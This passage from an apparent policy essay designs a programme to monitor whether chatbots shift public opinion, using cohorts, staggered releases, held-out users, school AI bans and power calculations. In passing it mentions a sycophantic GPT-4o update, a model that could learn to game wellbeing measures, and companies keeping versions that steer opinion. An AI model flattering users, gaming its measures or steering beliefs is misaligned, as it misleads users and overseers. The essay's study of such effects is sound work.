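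| Those parents become more favourable than they would have been | Compare changes in opinion among more and less exposed parents |
| The change lasts | Ask the same parents again a year later |
| Parents act on it | Track applications to private schools |

If the answers lean towards private schools but parents' opinions don't change, the third step is wrong. If opinions change but the answers don't lean that way, the evaluators should look for another cause, such as a scandal in the state schools.

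Paul also advises planners to ask what could break each link. The guards in his example might sell their weapons or join the insurgents. Parents might use several chatbots that lean in different directions, or ignore the answers because they can't afford the fees.

This method can keep a wrong theory alive. Paul imagines a case where security has improved but people don't feel safer. He would still assume that better security makes people feel safer, and would look for a missing step, perhaps that people must first hear about the improvement. He may be right, but an assessor who adds a step after every failure never has to admit a mistake. The organisers could prevent this by publishing the path in advance and testing any later addition on new data.

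A written path also covers only influence that somebody already suspects, so the programme should track opinion on perhaps 20 other subjects, picked at random from a long list.

### Defining exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from research on air pollution. Ambient exposure is the pollution in a city's air, and personal exposure is what one resident breathes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a system directly. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and shared information, as when an insurer uses AI to decide a claim.

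Parikh and colleagues propose recording five things about each person:

- **Access:** whether the person has the devices, connection and skills to use AI.
- **Tools:** which systems the person uses, and through which channels.
- **Intensity:** how often and how long they use them, and whether use is rising.
- **Purpose:** whether they use AI for work, health, emotional support or something else.
- **Dependency:** how far they rely on it.

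In the private-school study, what people use AI for matters more than how much they use it. A programmer who uses AI for eight hours a day may never have asked it about schools. The high-exposure group should therefore consist of parents who have discussed education with a chatbot, even if they use it only once a week.

Company logs can't supply the comparison group, because they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues liken this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Surveys can reach everyone, but people misjudge how much they use digital products. If a survey misclassifies 20 percent of each group, a true difference of 1 point between them will appear as 0.6. The programme could reduce this error by checking some people's answers against usage records from their phones, with their consent.

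Exposure is also tied to education. Parikh and colleagues analyse an American survey of 1,163 adults in which 73 percent of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Comparing heavy and light users therefore partly means comparing graduates and non-graduates. If a political campaign about student debt changed graduates' opinions, the change could look like an effect of AI unless analysts compared people with similar education.

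### Fixing a baseline and following a cohort

It is too late for the organisers to survey people before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they can repeat, word for word, questions that other surveys asked before then. Comparing the answers would show how opinion has changed, though not why. A survey now can still provide a proper baseline for products that don't exist yet.

The programme would then follow a cohort, a fixed group of people whom researchers contact repeatedly. The controlled trials of chatbot use that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to 12 weeks. A cohort could continue for years, but its members would choose their own exposure.

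Parikh and colleagues sketch a cohort study of whether chatbots contribute to depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17. It would include only those who had never had a diagnosis, record their chatbot use for 12 months and count new episodes of depression. They acknowledge that adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots, and that the chatbots will change during the study.

They also recommend target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run and then imitate each part of it with observational data. For companion chatbots and depression, they might proceed as follows:

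1. **Eligibility.** Include adolescents who have never had a diagnosis of depression or used a companion chatbot.
2. **Treatments.** Compare starting to use one regularly with not starting.
3. **Assignment.** A trial would assign these at random. Instead, match each person who starts with someone who doesn't but has similar mental health, family income, social media use and friendships.
4. **Starting date.** Begin following both members of the pair on the day one of them starts.
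5. **Outcome.** Count new episodes of depression over the next 12 months.
6. **Analysis.** Keep everyone in their original group, even if they later stop or start.

The starting date and the final rule prevent the common error of leaving out people who quit early. Suppose 1,000 adolescents start using a companion chatbot, and 100 of them become depressed and stop within three months. An emulated trial would include those 100, whereas a study that recruited current users in the fourth month would miss them all and might even count them as non-users.

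The matching is weaker than random assignment because it balances only what researchers have measured. If loneliness leads people both to chatbots and to depression, and the study didn't measure it, chatbots will look more harmful than they are. The method also needs a comparison group of people who haven't started using the product. People who still avoid general chatbots may be too unusual to make a good comparison, so the method works better for new products and features.

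### Staggered releases and held-out users

A company could create better comparisons by releasing a product at different times in different places. Suppose a chatbot gains a new memory feature in region A in March and in region B in September. Between February and August, the average rating of private schools rises from 52 to 55 in A and from 50 to 52 in B. The estimated effect of the feature is

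(55 − 52) − (52 − 50) = 1 point.

Subtracting region B's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both regions equally, such as a national election. The estimate would still be wrong if a local event had moved opinion in only one of them. A company could reduce that risk by releasing the feature to dozens of regions in random order. If it released the feature everywhere on the same day, evaluators could only compare opinion before and after the release.

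An even better comparison is a held-out group. The company would randomly choose some consenting users, withhold the new feature from them for a year and have outsiders survey them alongside users who have it. Companies already run A/B tests of this kind, but OpenAI's test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update measured clicks and usage, not users' opinions.

A held-out group, which stays on the old version of a product, shows only the difference between the old version's effects and the new one's. If both versions push opinion the same way by the same amount, the test will find no difference, and conversations between people in the two groups could hide part of any real difference. The company would also have to keep the old version running, and some users would go without an improvement. Because the company shouldn't withhold safety fixes from those users, this method is better for testing features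 than whole models.

### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

Governments sometimes change people's exposure to AI. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating such changes as natural experiments, in which an outside event alters exposure for some people but not for others.

Two large school districts began restricting generative AI in September 2026. New York City suspended student use for a year from preschool through eighth grade (about age 14), affecting nearly 600,000 students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The Los Angeles district blocked generative AI on its own devices for an estimated 378,000 students of all ages, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

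New York's AI ban covers eighth graders but not ninth graders, so researchers could compare the two grades. Students would write an argument without AI, and markers would score it out of 100. Ninth graders will probably do better because they are older, so the researchers would also need to test both grades in a city without a ban. If ninth graders lead by 6 points there and by 4 points in New York, and the two gaps were equal the year before the ban, the ban may have raised eighth graders' scores by 2 points.

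Several other changes could produce the same result:

- **Screen time.** New York introduced limits on screen time along with the ban. K-12 Dive reports recommended caps of 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. Because these caps also end after eighth grade, the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the AI ban. Los Angeles had restricted screen time earlier in the summer.
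- **Phones.** New York State had banned smartphones in schools a year earlier, as Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, notes. A comparison city in the same state would have the same ban, which would remove much of this problem.
- **Parents.** Both districts faced pressure from parents who wanted restrictions. Such parents may have cut their children's AI use at home as well.
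- **High schools.** Ninth graders are not free to use AI as they like. Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, reports that at most 50,000 older students may use five approved tools, with weekly time limits.
- **Other districts.** Google plans to give schools a switch that turns its AI on or off, according to Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*. Schools in the comparison city might turn it off halfway through the study.

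The bans also leave much of students' exposure to AI in place. *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* (Ross, 2026) points out that students can still use chatbots on their own devices at home. New York's teachers may use AI to plan lessons, and *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) says it is very difficult for a district to keep generative AI out of its digital tools. If students' total AI use had a 5-point effect, proportional to use, and only a fifth of that use took place on school devices, a ban that ended all of the use on school devices would change the outcome by only 1 point.

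The number of students makes the evidence look stronger than it is. New York made one decision for all 600,000, so a new reading curriculum or a teachers' strike in the same year would affect them together. Researchers would need many districts that adopted bans at different times, rather than more test results from New York.

They also had almost no time to measure a baseline. New York announced its policy just over a week before the school year, and *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles ban surprised the school board. One advantage of the surprise is that few students or teachers could have changed their habits in anticipation. Old essays and test results could still provide a baseline for writing, but probably not for students' opinions.

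Researchers may learn more from the end of the bans than from their beginning. If New York lets students use AI again in 2027 but keeps the screen limits, researchers can see whether any difference in writing disappears. Both cities soon abandoned the ChatGPT bans they had imposed in the winter of 2022–23, so researchers should survey students this school year in case these bans are lifted too.

### Choosing measures and a sample size

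For opinions, the simplest measure is a set of fixed questions that never mention AI. Suppose the programme asks 10,000 parents to rate private schools from 0 to 100 and asks them again a year later. Half have high exposure and half have low exposure. The ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and each person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.7. The calculation has three steps:

standard deviation of individual changes = 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 19.4

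standard error of the difference between groups = 19.4 × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) ≈ 0.39

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × 0.39 ≈ 1.1 points.

The 2.8 is the usual multiplier for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Even with 10,000 people, the programme would therefore probably miss a half-point difference.

Detecting 0.5 points would take about 47,000 people, because halving the detectable difference requires four times the sample. Detecting 0.1 points would take about 1.2 million. If each interview costs $50, two rounds would cost $1 million with 10,000 people and $4.7 million with 47,000.

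The design matters as much as the budget:

| Design, starting with 10,000 people | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Same people twice, two groups of 5,000 | 1.1 points |
| The same, but 30 percent drop out | 1.3 points |
| Same people twice, groups of 9,000 and 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| Different people in the second survey, equal groups | 2.0 points |

Surveying the same people each time removes much of the variation between individuals, but answering the same questions repeatedly may itself affect their opinions. The organisers could check for this by adding some new people to the second survey.

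A larger sample does nothing to correct a biased question. Suppose high-exposure parents answer through an app and low-exposure parents answer by telephone. Between the surveys, somebody changes "private schools" to "fee-paying schools" in the app, which lowers ratings by 1 point. If AI has raised the high-exposure group's ratings by 1 point, the two effects cancel:

measured difference = 1 (AI) − 1 (wording) = 0.

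The programme would report no drift, and with 47,000 people it would report this with more confidence. If the wording had changed for both groups, most of the error would have cancelled out in the comparison.

Giving the old wording to a random half of the app group would reveal the problem, but the estimate of the wording effect would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, as large as the effect itself. Leaving the wording unchanged would be better. If a change is unavoidable, the organisers could test both versions on a large separate sample.

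The programme should measure more than opinion scores. It could also record how varied people's arguments are and how well they perform a task without AI, as in the proposed test of court clerks. Mitchell and colleagues discuss using models to estimate people's psychological traits from their writing, but warn that such estimates need careful validation. They would be particularly risky here, because a chatbot's help with writing may make a person's traits appear to have changed when only their prose is different.

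### Who collects and who publishes

No single organisation should control the whole programme. AI companies would supply usage records and run the held-out groups, a survey organisation would interview people, and a separate research body would link the data and publish the results. The companies could check the report for personal information and security risks, but they couldn't delay it or remove an unwelcome finding, a protection METR didn't have against Anthropic's redactions.

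Parikh and colleagues compare AI companies to drug makers, which must monitor their products after they go on sale. Government reporting rules give researchers independent access to data on drugs. For AI, they call for mandatory data sharing, independent audits and registries of exposure. Without such rules, a company could leave the programme after one bad result, and the survey organisation would have to rely on donated chat histories and people's own reports of their use.

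### Setting the trigger in advance

If the panel found a difference of 1.2 points, a company could call it trivial and a critic could call it alarming. The organisers should therefore decide beforehand how large a change matters. Suppose they choose 1 point a year. With 10,000 people, the margin of error is about 0.8 points, and the rule might work like this:

| Estimated difference | 95 percent interval | Response |
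|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | Report that any difference is probably below 1 point |
| 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | Report that the result is inconclusive and enlarge the panel |
| 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | Report a difference of uncertain size and repeat the survey |
| 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Begin an investigation |

If users and non-users differed, investigators would check whether the chatbots' answers leaned the same way as the users and ask the company to run a held-out test. The difference alone shouldn't force the company to withdraw a model, because AI may not have caused it. If the test confirmed the effect, the company would have to correct the answers or explain publicly why it would not.

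Monitoring 20 topics at once, like testing every day, makes false alarms more likely. Dai and colleagues handle this in their Reddit monitor by dividing a fixed error rate among the topics they watch. Dividing the usual 5 percent among 20 topics leaves 0.25 percent for each, which raises the smallest detectable difference in the panel from 1.1 to about 1.5 points.

Their monitor also lets its operators restart the tests when a company releases a new model, which helps them see what each release did. But a programme that reset its baseline every time could miss a slow drift. If each of 12 releases moved opinion by 0.3 points, no single shift would be large enough to detect, yet the total would be 3.6 points. The programme should keep its original baseline alongside any newer ones.

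### Safeguards and their costs

Four rules would protect the programme from failures that damaged the wartime assessments:

| Safeguard | Failure it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measures out of rewards | Gaming, as with the body count | Developers can't train a model directly to improve them |
| Publish distributions as well as averages | Aggregation that hides divided groups | Larger samples and a higher risk of identifying people |
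| Keep collectors independent of those they judge | Optimism bias | Slower access to data and duplicated work |
| Add a few close local studies | Loss of context | Years of skilled researchers' time |

Contrary to the first rule, Mitchell and colleagues would use long-term measures of users' wellbeing and skills as training feedback, so that models learn to benefit people over months instead of pleasing them in the moment. They have a good argument, since a company that can measure a harm ought to reduce it. But a model might learn to make users sound more independent without making them more independent. As a compromise, the company could train on some measures while outsiders control others that it never sees. If the training measures improved and the hidden ones didn't, that would show the training measures had become misleading.

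Publishing the spread of changes for different groups would help reveal changes in opposite directions that cancel out in an average, although some of the spread would come from chance variation in ratings. The main objection is that a detailed table could identify someone in a small town or an unusual occupation. The research body could withhold figures for groups below a minimum size, but this might hide a serious effect on a small minority.

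Independent researchers have biases too. An alarming result may bring a researcher more attention than a reassuring one, and a body whose funding depends on public concern has a reason to sustain that concern. Publishing the analysis plan in advance and every result afterwards would limit this bias, as well as a company's bias towards reassuring results.

Researchers might spend a year in six places, such as a school, a newsroom and a town council, and write detailed accounts of how people there use AI. They could find that parents trust a chatbot for information about schools because the local newspaper has closed, a reason no rating scale would reveal. However, six places can't represent a country, and an author can choose which stories to tell. The organisers could partly address these problems by selecting the places at random and using the accounts to explain the survey results rather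 than to estimate national figures.

The main objection to the programme is that it would require a record of what people ask chatbots and what they believe. A government could use this record to find its opponents, and a thief could use it for blackmail. Mitchell and colleagues propose dynamic consent, which lets people change what they share as the study continues. They also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random errors to data before they leave a person's device.

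In a simple version, each phone reports whether its owner has discussed private schools with a chatbot, but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the true share is *p*, the share of phones that report "yes" is

0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*).

If 30 percent report "yes", *p* is 10 percent. Nobody can be sure about any one owner, but the programme would need about nine times as many people for the same precision. The errors would also make it harder to compare a person's conversations with changes in their opinions, which the programme most needs to do. For that comparison, it would have to rely on a smaller group who agreed to share accurate records.

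Others may object that these tools would help anyone who wants to steer opinion. The Dutch army study by Jasper and colleagues shows that this concern is realistic. Its "toolbox" of methods for measuring attempts to influence behaviour is meant partly to make such attempts more effective and predictable, and it includes randomised trials and the before-and-after comparison of two groups described above. A propagandist could use a test that detects whether a chatbot has shifted opinion to find out which chatbot shifts it most.

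Armies already have these methods and would keep them even if nobody monitored AI. The greater danger comes from new data on which messages move which people. The programme could reduce this danger by publishing how far opinion moved but not the wording that moved it, and by giving full records only to supervised researchers. Neither rule would stop an AI company from privately running held-out tests and keeping the version that moved opinion in the direction the company preferred.
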